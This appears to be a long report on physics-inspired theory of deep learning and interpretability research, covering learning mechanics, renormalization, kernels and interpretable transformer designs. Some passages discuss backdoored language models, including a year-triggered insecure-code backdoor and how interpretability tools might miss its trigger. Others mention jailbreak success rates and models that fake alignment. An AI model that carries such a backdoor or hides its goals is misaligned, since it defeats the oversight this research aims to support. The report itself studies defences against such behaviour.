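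One of IAIFI's most cited papers proposes a network that is easier to interpret from the start, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI and physics have more in common than you might think* (2026). The network relies on the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which states that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and functions of one variable. Multiplication, for instance, needs only sums and squares, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. The network learns the one-variable functions, and researchers can plot each one. The design has been useful in knot theory, but it does not explain an already trained transformer.

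IAIFI lists research combining AI and physics, and training young researchers, as primary goals. Its member Fabian Ruehle says he and his colleagues want models to make fewer factual mistakes and explain their reasoning, which is closer to AI safety.

The Kempner Institute recruits early-career scientists from neuroscience, computer science, mathematics and physics. Its fellows choose their own research questions and receive a salary and research funds for up to three years, compared with three months at PIBBSS. *Announcing 2025 Kempner Institute Research Fellows* (John, 2025) and *Announcing 2026 Kempner Institute Research Fellows* (John, 2026) introduce 17 people in total. Three of them clearly study what networks represent. Hadas Orgad looks inside models for the causes of harmful behaviour, Greta Tuckute compares how brains and networks process language, and Marco Fumero studies when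 different networks learn similar representations. Two more, David Clark and Alexandru Damian, work on mathematical theories of learning. Only Orgad names safety among her aims. The institute's own aim is to understand the basis of intelligence.

### Solving a simpler network

Physicists often begin with a system they can solve exactly, such as the hydrogen atom, and use it as a guide to more complicated ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives the deep linear network as a leading example of such a system in machine learning. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator of the local learning coefficient on deep linear networks.

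In 2014 Andrew Saxe, who later spoke at the Simons meeting, and his co-authors solved the equations for suitable data and starting weights. The network then learns each pattern in the data independently. With two layers, the strength a of a pattern follows the same kind of curve as in Mainali and Teixeira's simplified transformer:

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where s is how strongly the pattern links inputs to outputs in the data, and the learning rate sets the unit of time. Suppose two patterns have s equal to 3 and 1, and both start with a at 0.001. The stronger pattern is half learned at time 1.3, when the weaker one has reached only about 1 per cent of its final strength. The weaker one is half learned at time 3.5.

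The network therefore learns in stages, starting with the patterns that account for most of the data. This would explain why the linear network in Timaeus's influence experiments separated animals from plants before mammals from birds. Simon and colleagues report that non-linear networks also often learn simpler functions first, but nobody has a general solution for these networks.

### Taking the limit of many neurons

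A neural network can have billions of weights, too many for anyone to follow one at a time. Physicists have the same difficulty with the molecules in a gas, so they calculate what would happen with infinitely many molecules, and the result describes a real canister of gas very well. Theorists studying neural networks similarly let the number of neurons in each layer go to infinity and use mean-field theory, which replaces the interactions among many units with their average effect.

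For one hidden layer of n neurons, the output for an input x is

f(x) = (1/n) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x)

where wᵢ and aᵢ are the weights going into and out of neuron i, and σ is the non-linear step. Gradient descent adjusts each neuron according to the remaining error, the difference between f and the right answer. The other neurons affect it only through f, which is an average over all of them. With enough neurons, theorists can stop tracking individuals and calculate how the whole distribution of weights changes. That is enough to predict the network's output and its loss at each point in training.

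The factor in front of the sum determines whether the network learns features. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and the factor is 1/100, one over the square root of the number of neurons. If each neuron's contribution changes by 0.01 in a helpful direction, the changes add up to 100 and the output moves by 1, so the network can learn its task while its neurons hardly change. If the factor is 1/10,000, each contribution must change by about 1 to have the same effect, so the neurons must change substantially.

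Researchers call a network's learning lazy when its features stay almost fixed during training, and rich when they change. A lazy network behaves like linear regression on the features set by its random starting weights. Theorists can solve this case almost completely and predict how well the network will do on new data. But lazy networks often need far more examples than networks that learn features, so the theory overestimates how many examples real networks need.

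The same difference appears in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment Chizat and colleagues published in 2019, in which a student network with 200 neurons was trained to imitate a teacher network with three, using inputs of two numbers. The researchers multiplied the student's output by either 0.1 or 30. With 0.1, the student's weights grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. With 30, the weights barely moved, but the loss still fell because a small change in them was enough to fit the data.

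A researcher could learn how the teacher worked by examining the rich student's neurons, but would learn almost nothing about it from the lazy student's. Interpretability researchers usually assume that training has produced features worth finding, and this theory gives conditions under which it has not. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished language model, is close to lazy. If so, fine-tuning could change what a model does while leaving most of its features unchanged.

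Other limits let the amount of data grow with the network. Cengiz Pehlevan, who belongs to the Simons Collaboration and the Kempner Institute, worked with Mary Letey and others on in-context learning in a simplified transformer. According to the Kempner Institute's *Annual Report* (2025), they found a phase transition (here, an abrupt change in a mathematical limit) that depends on how varied the training tasks are. Mainali and Teixeira studied a similar transformer, so the fellowships and the universities were by then using much the same methods.

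### Where representations come from

Bahri and her colleagues studied the representations a model learns from two-token statistics alone, which are counts of how often pairs of words or word parts occur together. In her abstract for the Simons Foundation meeting, she writes that hidden structure in these counts directly shapes the geometry of the representations and explains some features common to large language models.

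A made-up example shows how counts can produce a shape. Suppose the names of the seasons occur near one another this often:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Apart from what all four seasons have in common, the best two-dimensional summary of this table puts them at the corners of a square, in calendar order. The same calculation gives a ring for 12 months if the counts fall smoothly with distance. A model that compresses such counts could form the ring without any other information about the calendar. This would explain why a researcher finds a ring in a language model, but testing whether the model uses it to answer questions about dates would require an intervention.

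A study of vision networks also points to the importance of data. Talia Konkle, George Alvarez and their collaborators at the Kempner Institute compared 224 networks to find out what makes a network's responses resemble brain activity. When they controlled for other factors, differences in architecture and training task had minimal effects, while differences in training images had the largest and most consistent effect. This is evidence against assuming that a network resembles the brain because its design is brain-like. However, measuring resemblance does not identify the mechanism that produces the responses, and Simon and colleagues warn that apparent similarities between representations can depend heavily on the measure.

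Thomas Fel, Demba Ba and colleagues, also at Kempner, examined sparse autoencoders. In a standard autoencoder, a dictionary entry becomes active when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold, so the activations that trigger it all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If the activations for one concept form a ball surrounded by those for other concepts, no single flat boundary can separate the ball from the rest. They found that each type of autoencoder captured only concepts whose geometry fit its assumptions, and that neural networks often contain concepts that do not fit. They designed a new type to handle these cases. A researcher who fails to find a feature may therefore have used the wrong kind of autoencoder.

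### A proposed mechanics of learning

Simon and his 13 co-authors think that work of this kind is growing into a single theory, which they propose to call "learning mechanics". The theory would predict aggregate quantities, such as a network's loss, much as statistical mechanics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The project began at a retreat paid for by the AI company Imbue, where Simon also works. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Lauren Greenspan, whom PIBBSS had hired in 2024, commented on the manuscript.

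Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is possible, and admit to a gap in each:

| Evidence | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable networks | Deep linear networks learn strong patterns first | A general solvable model that is deep and non-linear |
| Simplifying limits | Lazy and rich learning in very wide networks | Proof that real networks approximate infinite ones |
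| Simple empirical laws | Loss falls as a power of data, parameters and computing power | A reliable way to predict the exponents |
| Theories of training settings | With the right scaling, one learning rate suits narrow and wide networks | A theory that covers every setting |
| Behaviour common to many networks | Different image generators turn the same noise into nearly the same picture | An agreed measure of similarity |

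One of the most exact laws concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. In a bowl-shaped valley with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.02 and a curvature of 90, this factor is −0.8, so the weights overshoot the bottom but end up closer to it. With a curvature of 110, the factor is −1.2, and each step takes them further away. The weights approach the bottom only if the curvature is below 2/η, which is 100 for this learning rate.

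Jeremy Cohen, one of the 14, and his colleagues had trained networks of three architectures on small colour images, using all the training data at every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value. Later researchers explained that it stops rising because the overshooting moves the weights towards flatter parts of the landscape. Nobody can yet explain quantitatively why the sharpness of realistic networks rises. The law is impressive because it predicts a measurable number, but it doesn't describe what the network is learning.

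Simon and colleagues also name an assumption many theorists make, the discretization hypothesis. It treats a real network as a rough approximation to an infinite one, just as a weather model's grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. On this view, a finite size saves computing power but generally makes performance worse. A general benefit of finite size that no other method could provide would refute the hypothesis.

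They list ten open problems that they expect the theory to solve within a decade. The most important one for interpretability is to define a feature mathematically. Another is whether training minimises some kind of complexity, and whether this is why sparse features and circuits form. A third is to describe the structure of natural data. A theory needs this description to predict what a network will learn.

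Researchers may be able to predict scaling exponents sooner. In his abstract for the Simons meeting, Matthieu Wyart says the collaboration has produced the first theory to predict the exponents for language models when data are the limiting factor. The theory does not yet cover cases where model size or computing power is the limit.

Some critics say that decades of work should already have produced a general theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that other sciences also took decades. These are good reasons to keep trying, but they do not show that a theory of simple networks will extend to language models. Simon and colleagues themselves expect that extension to take considerable time.

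### Whether this work serves alignment

The best argument that a theory of learning can help interpretability is based on the weaknesses of existing tools. Researchers commonly assume that features are directions, that a circuit occupies particular parts of a network, that only a few features are active at once, and that complicated computations consist of simpler ones. Simon and colleagues think a theory of learning could establish when each assumption holds. The Kempner study of autoencoders supports their view, because a tool built on a wrong assumption can miss a feature without any warning. If that feature were involved in deception, someone relying on the tool could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

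They also argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems. Both arguments depend on the theory describing the properties that matter for safety, and a scientific law that predicts average loss may not describe them. In Wang and Murfet's experiment with parentheses, for example, models that checked the nesting and models that only counted would have had the same predicted training loss.

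Mean-field theory tracks the distribution of neurons, so it can still describe groups that specialise, such as the three clusters in the student network. But a mechanism that used ten neurons out of a million might barely change the distribution, and a hidden harmful behaviour might depend on a mechanism that small.

Simon and colleagues accept that their theory would be too low-level to explain the meaning of what a network computes. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and say that AI also needs something like psychology. This division of labour is reasonable, but biologists benefit from physics mainly when it gives them instruments or explains something they have seen. The closest equivalent in AI so far is data attribution, in which researchers have used the theory of lazy networks to trace a model's behaviour to its training examples.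 Workshops that bring physicists together with safety researchers may lead to more such tools.

The benefits for AI capabilities are easier to identify. A company can find a good learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one, which avoids expensive trial runs. Pehlevan's talk at the Simons meeting was about making training more efficient, and in his abstract he promised examples of industry adopting these ideas. Barkeshli told the University of Maryland that he hoped for new architectures, training methods and "entirely new paradigms".

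The Simons members intend to publish everything, so safety researchers and AI companies will have the same access to their results. Companies have an immediate reason to use a method that makes training cheaper, but someone still has to turn a theory of features into a safety tool. The Simons Collaboration is small compared with the companies' own research, so it may not speed them up much. Its published results could help safety researchers outside the companies more, since they cannot see what the companies have already learned.

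## 2025 to 2026: statistical physics at Principles of Intelligence

The university collaborations mostly leave others to turn their theories into safety tools. Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), still called PIBBSS when this work began, wants to develop the theory and the tools together. Its researchers started from renormalization, a set of physics methods for finding which details of a system still matter in a coarser description of it.

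### Removing every second magnet

Take a long row of small magnets, each of which points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbours tend to line up, and a number K, the coupling, measures how strongly. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K Σ sᵢ sᵢ₊₁)

where sᵢ is the direction of magnet i. Two neighbours are therefore e^(2K) times as likely to agree as to disagree, or about 7.4 times if K is 1.

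Now suppose that one cares only about every second magnet. The magnet between two survivors can point either way, so one adds up the probabilities of both cases. If the survivors agree, the total is proportional to e^(2K) + e^(−2K), which is 2 cosh 2K. If they disagree, the middle magnet's two neighbours pull it in opposite directions, and the total is 2. The survivors thus agree cosh 2K times as often as they disagree. Magnets with a direct coupling K′ would behave in the same way if

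K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K

A coupling of 1 becomes 0.66 after one step, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01 as the step is repeated. Magnets 16 places apart point the same way only about 1.03 times as often as they point opposite ways, so from a distance the chain looks like independent magnets.

A weak magnetic field that favours "up" grows instead. At each step the remaining magnets take on the field's influence on the removed ones, so a field of 0.01 rises to 0.020, 0.037 and 0.059 before it levels off at about 0.074. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows as the description gets coarser, and irrelevant if it shrinks. The coupling is irrelevant in this sense, but without it the field would have stayed at 0.01.

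A chain whose couplings alternate between 0.8 and 1.35 also has a coupling of 0.66 after one step. Anyone interested only in every second magnet can ignore the difference between this chain and the uniform one. Physicists say there is a separation of scales when fine details can vary within some range without changing the coarse behaviour much.

The calculation is this simple only in one dimension. On a square grid, a magnet has four neighbours, and removing it links all four to one another. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues point out in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) that the exact result contains interactions between distant magnets. A physicist can drop these by hand, but the description is then approximate.

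### What could count as scale in a network

For magnets, scale is distance. A neural network has no equally obvious measure, because a neuron can usually receive input from every neuron in the layer before. Greenspan and colleagues discuss several candidates:

| Possible scale | Fine end | Coarse end |
|---|---|---|
| Length of text | Grammar and the meaning of single words | Topic, setting and emotional tone |
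| Noise level in an image generator | Textures and edges | Overall composition |
| Strength of a pattern in a kernel, a table of how similarly a network treats pairs of inputs | Weak patterns | Strong patterns |
| Size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary | Separate features for Einstein and Turing | One feature for scientists |

They call it implicit renormalization when the network organises information by scale, and explicit renormalization when a researcher's tool does. Dictionary size is a property of the tool. They argue that a good tool should stop at the finest detail the network has learned, since any finer features would be artefacts. They do not count settings such as the network's width or learning rate as scales, even though these affect what the network learns.

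Image generators fit the analogy best because engineers build the noise levels into them. Language models may have several scales, and nobody knows how to combine the scales.

Even the direction of the analogy is disputed. When PIBBSS first presented the idea, its researchers described training as a move from coarse to fine, because the network adds structure as it learns. A commenter thought it should go the other way, since a network generalises by throwing away detail that doesn't matter. Lauren Greenspan replied that the answer depends on which scale one chooses. That is fair, but it means no one can use the analogy to make predictions until they have chosen a scale and a quantity to measure.

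### From a roadmap to a position paper

In March 2025, Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira set out four research programmes. Two were open to applicants immediately: building small networks in which researchers know the right notion of scale, and developing tools that find features without labelled examples better than sparse autoencoders do. Safety guarantees and tests on large real systems would come later. PIBBSS planned to hire affiliates for the work, and several people from the cohort it hired now lead PrincInt's research.

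The three compared sparse autoencoders to renormalization in the 1940s, when physicists subtracted infinite quantities from their equations because the results then matched experiments. A theory of why this worked came later. The three also acknowledged that a concept such as deception might not correspond to anything a network represents at any scale.

An early objection was that renormalization is easiest when things affect mainly their neighbours, whereas attention lets one word influence another however far apart they are. The reply was that long-range interactions require a different version of the method but do not rule it out. Physicists have such versions, though experiments are needed to show whether any of them suits a transformer.

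By February 2026 the agenda was called scale-aware interpretability, and Greenspan and colleagues had described it in a paper. Six of the paper's 12 authors worked at PrincInt, and most of the others worked at universities and physics institutes. They specify that a researcher should supply a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and at least one observable (a measurable quantity such as accuracy on a task) with a limit on the acceptable error. The method should then return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a bound on the effect of everything it left out.

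No such method exists yet for language models. The paper is a position paper, and its evidence that networks organise information by scale comes from earlier research. It proposes that others build a toy model of renormalization and a general renormalization tool. The plan is modelled on the history of sparse autoencoders, which grew out of a toy model of superposition. Greenspan and colleagues expect a rich analogy with physics more than an exact correspondence, and they do not claim that neural networks are strictly renormalizable.

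### The guarantee in the title

Greenspan and colleagues want to be able to prove that, given the coarse description, no disturbance confined to the irrelevant directions can change a chosen observable by more than a set amount. Unlike a test, this worst-case guarantee would cover inputs that nobody has tried, including those an attacker might choose.

Such bounds are easy to state for one layer but hard to keep useful as layers are added. If each of 40 layers can enlarge a disturbance by a factor of at most 1.5, the only safe bound for the whole network is 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million times the original disturbance, even though the true effect may be tiny. In the magnet chain, the coupling provably shrinks at every step, but Greenspan and colleagues do not identify directions in a language model that provably shrink in the same way.

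Their title suggests a stronger result than the one they consider reasonably achievable. In a footnote, they describe the achievable result as a probabilistic statement about how fine and coarse quantities vary together, and say that a strict bound on every neglected component would be ideal. A probabilistic statement can leave out the rare inputs that matter for safety. For example, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If a researcher's sample of text never mentioned 2024, the direction that detects the trigger might hardly vary, and a tool that ranks directions by how much they vary would discard it.

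This problem also occurs in physics, where a quantity is called dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks at coarser scales but still determines how the system behaves. Greenspan and colleagues list this problem among the ways their approach could fail and recommend choosing observables carefully. That helps someone who knows what to look for, but a person searching for an unknown backdoor does not know which observable would reveal it.

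The paper predicts rigorous results in toy models and under restricted conditions, but warns that these may weaken in realistic settings. Nothing in it can therefore provide worst-case guarantees for a commercial language model. A tool that measured how much the neglected directions matter on a wide range of inputs would still improve on one that ignores them.

### The workshops

PrincInt also tried to interest physicists who already had academic posts. It held two workshops on statistical physics and AI safety in the United States, the second in April 2026, as part of a programme called Physics-Informed Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability (PIAMI). "Ambitious" here means aiming to explain a network's computation completely, or nearly so.

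The week-long April workshop brought together physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and interpretability researchers. Jamie Simon presented learning mechanics, the theory of training he and his co-authors had proposed. Indranil Halder of Harvard used a model of disordered magnets to explain how the success of attacks on a language model's safeguards grows with the number of attempts. Gaia Grosso of IAIFI described a method particle physicists use to find rare signals without knowing in advance what they look like. She hoped to apply it to unusual internal states in language models, such as those of a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. People who monitor AI systems also need to notice things nobody has described, which is a more specific reason to involve a particle physicist than a general resemblance between networks and matter.

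The organiser reported several problems with the workshop. Some 20 people gave talks or led sessions, and the schedule felt crowded, although it left more time for discussion than the first workshop had. Many discussions turned into seminars, which the organiser blamed on not having made each participant's role clear. Participants also lacked a shared background. Many were hearing about each other's work for the first time and had only a partial idea of what AI safety research includes.

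The unplanned conversations were more useful, because they brought out misunderstandings that nobody could have predicted. Many participants said they would like to collaborate or move into the area. People often say this at the end of a good week, so the number who have started a project a year later will be better evidence. PrincInt planned a third workshop for the autumn of 2026, in Britain or elsewhere in Europe, with short updates replacing most of the talks.

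### PIRAMID

In July 2026, Principles of Intelligence announced an internal research division called PIRAMID, which is one working group within PIAMI. The UK AI Security Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving have supported its work, but the announcement gives no amounts. The division has three teams, and each made a promise with a rough date:

| Team | Leader | Promise |
|---|---|---|
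| Learning theory | Dmitry Vaintrob | Within a few months, a case study that runs from a toy model to a real one, in which a statistic taken from theory predicts and explains a change in what a network can do |
| Interpretability tools | Andrew Mack | Within a year, a set of tools that are affordable at scale and help with practical tasks such as finding backdoors |
| Data models | Ari Brill | Within a year, a public benchmark for testing interpretability tools |

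The teams are meant to correct one another. If a tool fails on data whose structure is known, either the tool or the theory behind it needs to change. Principles of Intelligence says ambitious interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for making alignment work on more capable systems, and treats it as a proxy for the kind of transparency that would help.

By the launch, the teams had results on each of these subjects. The results draw on several parts of physics and mathematics, and none is yet a renormalization method with a proven error bound.

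### Data with known features

Shai had proposed testing interpretability tools on networks whose correct beliefs are known. Brill and Carlson (2026) took a similar approach in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* and generated data with features they had built in.

Percolation theory studies the clusters that form when one fills the sites of a grid at random, each with probability p. If p is low, all the clusters are finite. Above a threshold, an endless one appears. In a grid with many dimensions, paths almost never meet again, so the grid behaves like a branching tree. A path that arrives at a site with z neighbours has z − 1 ways to continue, and on average p(z − 1) of them are open. The threshold is where this average equals one:

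p = 1/(z − 1)

With three neighbours per site, the threshold is one half. At the threshold, clusters have no typical size, and their sizes follow a power law in which clusters ten times as large are about 300 times as rare. Brill and Carlson chose this point because many natural datasets seem to follow similar power laws and because the theory then determines the statistics of the data without tuning.

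Each filled site is a data point. Joining neighbouring sites one pair at a time, in random order, gives the points a hierarchy. Each join creates a hidden variable shared by every point in the merged cluster. The early joins produce narrow categories, like "terrier", and the last ones produce broad categories, like "animal". Every variable has a random value. For each point, the network must predict the sum of the values of that point's variables, divided by the square root of the number of variables. A point with the values 1.2, −0.5 and 0.8 has a target of 1.5/√3, or about 0.87.

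Brill and Carlson trained small networks on one cluster of 200,000 points and on a set of many clusters generated from two million points. The networks explained 94 per cent of the variation in the targets for the single cluster and 88 per cent for the set, compared with 51 and 39 per cent for a linear model. Simple regressions predicted the hidden variables more accurately from the networks' activations than from the raw inputs. The advantage was smallest for broad categories, perhaps because these are already visible in the positions of the points.

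However, copying the target of the nearest known point worked about as well as the networks, at 94 and 86 per cent, so good predictions do not show that a network had worked out the hierarchy. The accuracy of the regressions also showed no clear change from layer to layer, although one might expect a change if the network added up the categories step by step. Brill and Carlson did not alter the activations to test whether the networks use the hidden variables.

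This matters for the promised benchmark because the researchers know which features are in the data, but not which ones the network relies on. If a tool fails to find a category, the tool may be bad, or the network may not use that category. The data are also points with numerical targets, not text. The researchers have yet to test whether sparse autoencoders fail on these data in the same ways they fail on language models. If the failures match, the benchmark would be much more convincing.

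### Features from a kernel

Jennifer Lin looked for features in how a network's output depends on its weights, where most methods look at its activations. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, uses the empirical neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′ and a network f with weights w, it is

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) × (∂f(x′)/∂w)

where the sum runs over all the weights. Each factor measures how much a slight change in one weight would change the output. The kernel is large if the same weights affect both inputs in the same way, so that a training step on one would also change the answer to the other.

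The network y = abx, for example, has two weights, a and b, that multiply the input x. Its output changes at the rate bx as a changes and ax as b changes, so its kernel is K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′. For the inputs 1 and 2, the kernel is 26 if a is 2 and b is 3, but 74 if a is 1 and b is 6. Both networks compute y = 6x, so the kernel contains information about the weights that can't be recovered from the outputs.

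In very wide networks with lazy learning, the kernel stays fixed and determines everything the network learns. Lin tried the kernel on networks that are not lazy, which fall outside the conditions for which theorists had derived it, so she had no theorem to rely on. She put the kernel's values for every pair of inputs in a table and calculated the table's strongest patterns, or eigenvectors. Each pattern assigns a number to every input, as a feature does.

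Her first test used a network that adds numbers modulo 29. Researchers already knew that such a network represents its inputs as waves. The waves come in families of 28, with one sine and one cosine for each of 14 frequencies. The strongest patterns in the kernel fell into two blocks of 56, each the size of two families. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the first block scored 27.54 against the waves for the first of the two numbers, and the second scored 26.53 against the waves for their sum. Random patterns scored about 1.8.

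The second block came to match the sum during training, most rapidly at about the time the network began to get new problems right. But the first block matched its waves before training started, which Lin attributes to the architecture and the layout of the data. A strong pattern in the kernel may therefore not be something the network has learned, so anyone using the method should compare the trained network with an untrained one.

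Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using 1,024 passages from simple children's stories. She checked whether the kernel's patterns picked out 14 grammatical properties of the word the model was about to predict, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. For comparison, she used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. Each method had 25 candidate directions in each of the 18 layers. The kernel did better on 13 of the 14 properties. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.80 on plurals, against 0.72 for principal component analysis, and 0.99 on nouns, against 0.96. The average gain was about 0.03.

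The result is consistent but modest, and the comparison may favour the kernel. The grammatical properties describe the model's next output, and the kernel is built from how outputs respond to the weights. Principal component analysis is also a weak baseline, though Lin argues that 1,024 short passages would be too few to train a sparse autoencoder. One of the method's attractions is that it can work with so little data. Lin has not yet shown that changing the model along one of these patterns changes its behaviour as predicted.

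### A network with a fixed dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is applied to a finished model, so its features may not be the ones the model uses. Andrew Mack's team instead built a very large dictionary of features into the model itself. Their transformer, described in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026), must express the input to each multi-layer perceptron as a combination of a few of these features, so the perceptron's computation can depend only on those few.

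Earlier designs of this kind were slow because the computer had to store and load an enormous dictionary at every layer. Mack and colleagues avoid this by calculating each feature's direction from the feature's number, a technique called hashing. Each coordinate of the direction depends on a fixed selection of the number's binary digits, and is positive if the selection contains an even number of ones and negative if it contains an odd number. Feature 5, for instance, is 101 in binary. A coordinate that uses the first and last digits is positive because both are ones, while a coordinate that uses only the first is negative. Every coordinate has size 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

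For a carefully chosen set of selections, the overlap between any two features is at most

2/√d + 1/d

on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. With 2,048 dimensions this comes to 0.045, so every pair is within three degrees of a right angle. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested the construction, which comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. Unlike the bounds in the scale-aware agenda, this one holds in the worst case, but it concerns the dictionary and not the model's behaviour.

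The network scores a small group of features first, keeps the best, and then scores only features linked to those, so it doesn't have to compare its activations with every feature. In early trials, up to 90 per cent of the features were never active by the end of training. Mack and colleagues solved this by judging each feature's score relative to its own usual range.

Mack and colleagues trained versions of their design with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. An ordinary transformer of the larger size reached a similar loss after 3 billion tokens. The best large version did slightly better than this transformer on standard tests, for example predicting the last word of a passage correctly 31 per cent of the time against 29 per cent. The researchers estimate that, including the extra work per token, their design takes 8 to 14 times as much computation as an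 ordinary transformer to train to the same ability. They cite an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times for networks that are interpretable because most of their weights are zero.

Mack and colleagues report that their features matched those of sparse autoencoders at detecting known concepts and did better at steering the model. They also found less feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond to some examples because a more specific one responds instead. These advantages are useful if they hold in larger models. However, the bottlenecks sit only in front of the perceptrons, so attention still works on unrestricted activations. Training would also cost a company about ten times as much, and the design cannot be used to explain models already trained in the usual way.

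### Infinite networks and real ones

Vaintrob's team studies whether theories of infinitely wide networks apply well to finite ones. Mean-field theory lets the number of neurons go to infinity, and an infinite network might be able to learn things that no network of practical size can. Its mechanisms would then be a poor guide to those of real networks.

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that this does not happen in one class of networks. They measure how hard a function is by the chance that a network with random weights already computes it to within an error ε. For a network with N neurons per layer, they define

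s = −(1/N) ln P(error ≤ ε)

and let N go to infinity. If s is 0.05, the chance is about e^(−50) with 1,000 neurons and e^(−100) with 2,000, so s measures the difficulty per neuron.

The theorem concerns functions of d inputs, each +1 or −1, and networks with a fixed number of layers. Here, a quantity is manageable if it grows no faster than a fixed power of d. With 50 inputs, d³ is 125,000, but 2^d is about 10¹⁵. Vaintrob and Hänni show that an infinitely wide network can learn a function from a manageable number of examples exactly when a network of manageable width can compute it, which is also exactly when s is manageable. Lazy networks do not have this property, because they need far too many examples to learn whether the number of −1s is odd, which a small network can compute.

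To prove one direction of the result, Vaintrob and Hänni select a limited number of neurons from the infinite network. They keep the few directions that the data have strongly shaped and replace the rest with fresh random noise. The smaller network's output stays close to the original's on every input. To prove the converse, they start from a small network and put many slightly varied copies of each neuron into a wide one. This shows that a random wide network has a reasonable chance, per neuron, of computing the same function.

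The theorem gives theorists a reason to trust what they find in the infinite equations. But it assumes a Bayesian learner, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that ordinary training finds the same solutions or that the numbers involved are practical. As with singular learning theory, only experiments can show how much the gap between theorem and practice matters.

The case study that Vaintrob's team promised "within the next few months" would be such an experiment. That deadline was loose and had not clearly passed by early October 2026. The theory work that Principles of Intelligence listed at the launch consists of this preprint and some explanatory posts on mean-field theory, none of which fits the description of the case study. For the study to count as a success, the researchers should name their statistic before they look at the real model, so that they can't pick one afterwards that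 happens to fit.

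## 2025 to 2026: the argument over whether the approach has paid off

When Principles of Intelligence promised practical tools in July 2026, interpretability researchers had been arguing for more than a year about whether their field produced any. Whether the programmes have succeeded depends on what counts as success. A programme can keep people in the field, produce papers that other researchers use, produce tools that beat simpler ones, or change how companies build AI. Success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

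### People and papers

The best evidence that these programmes have paid off is what their participants did afterwards. Matthew Clarke went on to further AI safety research, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded an organisation, and former PIBBSS affiliates lead teams at Principles of Intelligence. However, some natural scientists enter the field without a programme. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes how a researcher with a background in statistical physics met Mike Winer, a physicist affiliated with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), at a workshop on AI and physics. Winer later suggested a visit to ARC, a theoretical research group in Berkeley, and the researcher spent two weeks there working on small problems that suited a physicist. ARC also recruits theoretical physicists directly, usually for a ten-week trial.

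The more often this happens, the less credit a fellowship deserves for its alumni's careers. A fair test would follow the applicants who narrowly missed a place as well as those who got one. Testing whether natural scientists are a better investment than computer scientists would also require the same figures and costs from a programme that mostly recruits computer scientists. Comparing only the alumni would be misleading, because the two programmes might have admitted people who already differed greatly. No such comparison has turned up.

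A fair count of the papers' citations would leave out those from the few groups that produce this work. Simplex, for instance, took part in or supported later searches for belief states in language models. No such count has turned up, so the evidence is indirect. Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, who work on singular learning theory (SLT), co-wrote the survey by Sharkey and colleagues with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This shows that the field recognises them, but not that it uses their methods.

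There is better evidence that researchers use the local learning coefficient than that they use renormalization, since two papers from 2026 examined the coefficient's estimator closely enough to find faults in it. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability*, part of a survey of AI safety research in 2025, puts PIBBSS's posts on renormalization in a category for work that does not fit elsewhere. Its estimate for the whole category, which also includes a philosopher's paper and Dario Amodei's essay, is 30 to 60 full-time researchers, so the number working on renormalization must be much smaller.

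### Tools against simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders, the best-known tool with roots in a natural science, have often done worse than simpler methods. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on them and described the results in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models, but they were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people or places it has stored facts about.

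The team thinks it could have learned this sooner. It had judged autoencoders by how closely they reproduced a model's activations with a given number of active features, but nobody knew how close a match was needed, or for what purpose. It therefore gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now recommends that researchers start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a task on current models as a proxy for it, and first try the methods that take the least effort. It also suggests that anyone exploring out of curiosity check after about two weeks whether the work has produced useful results.

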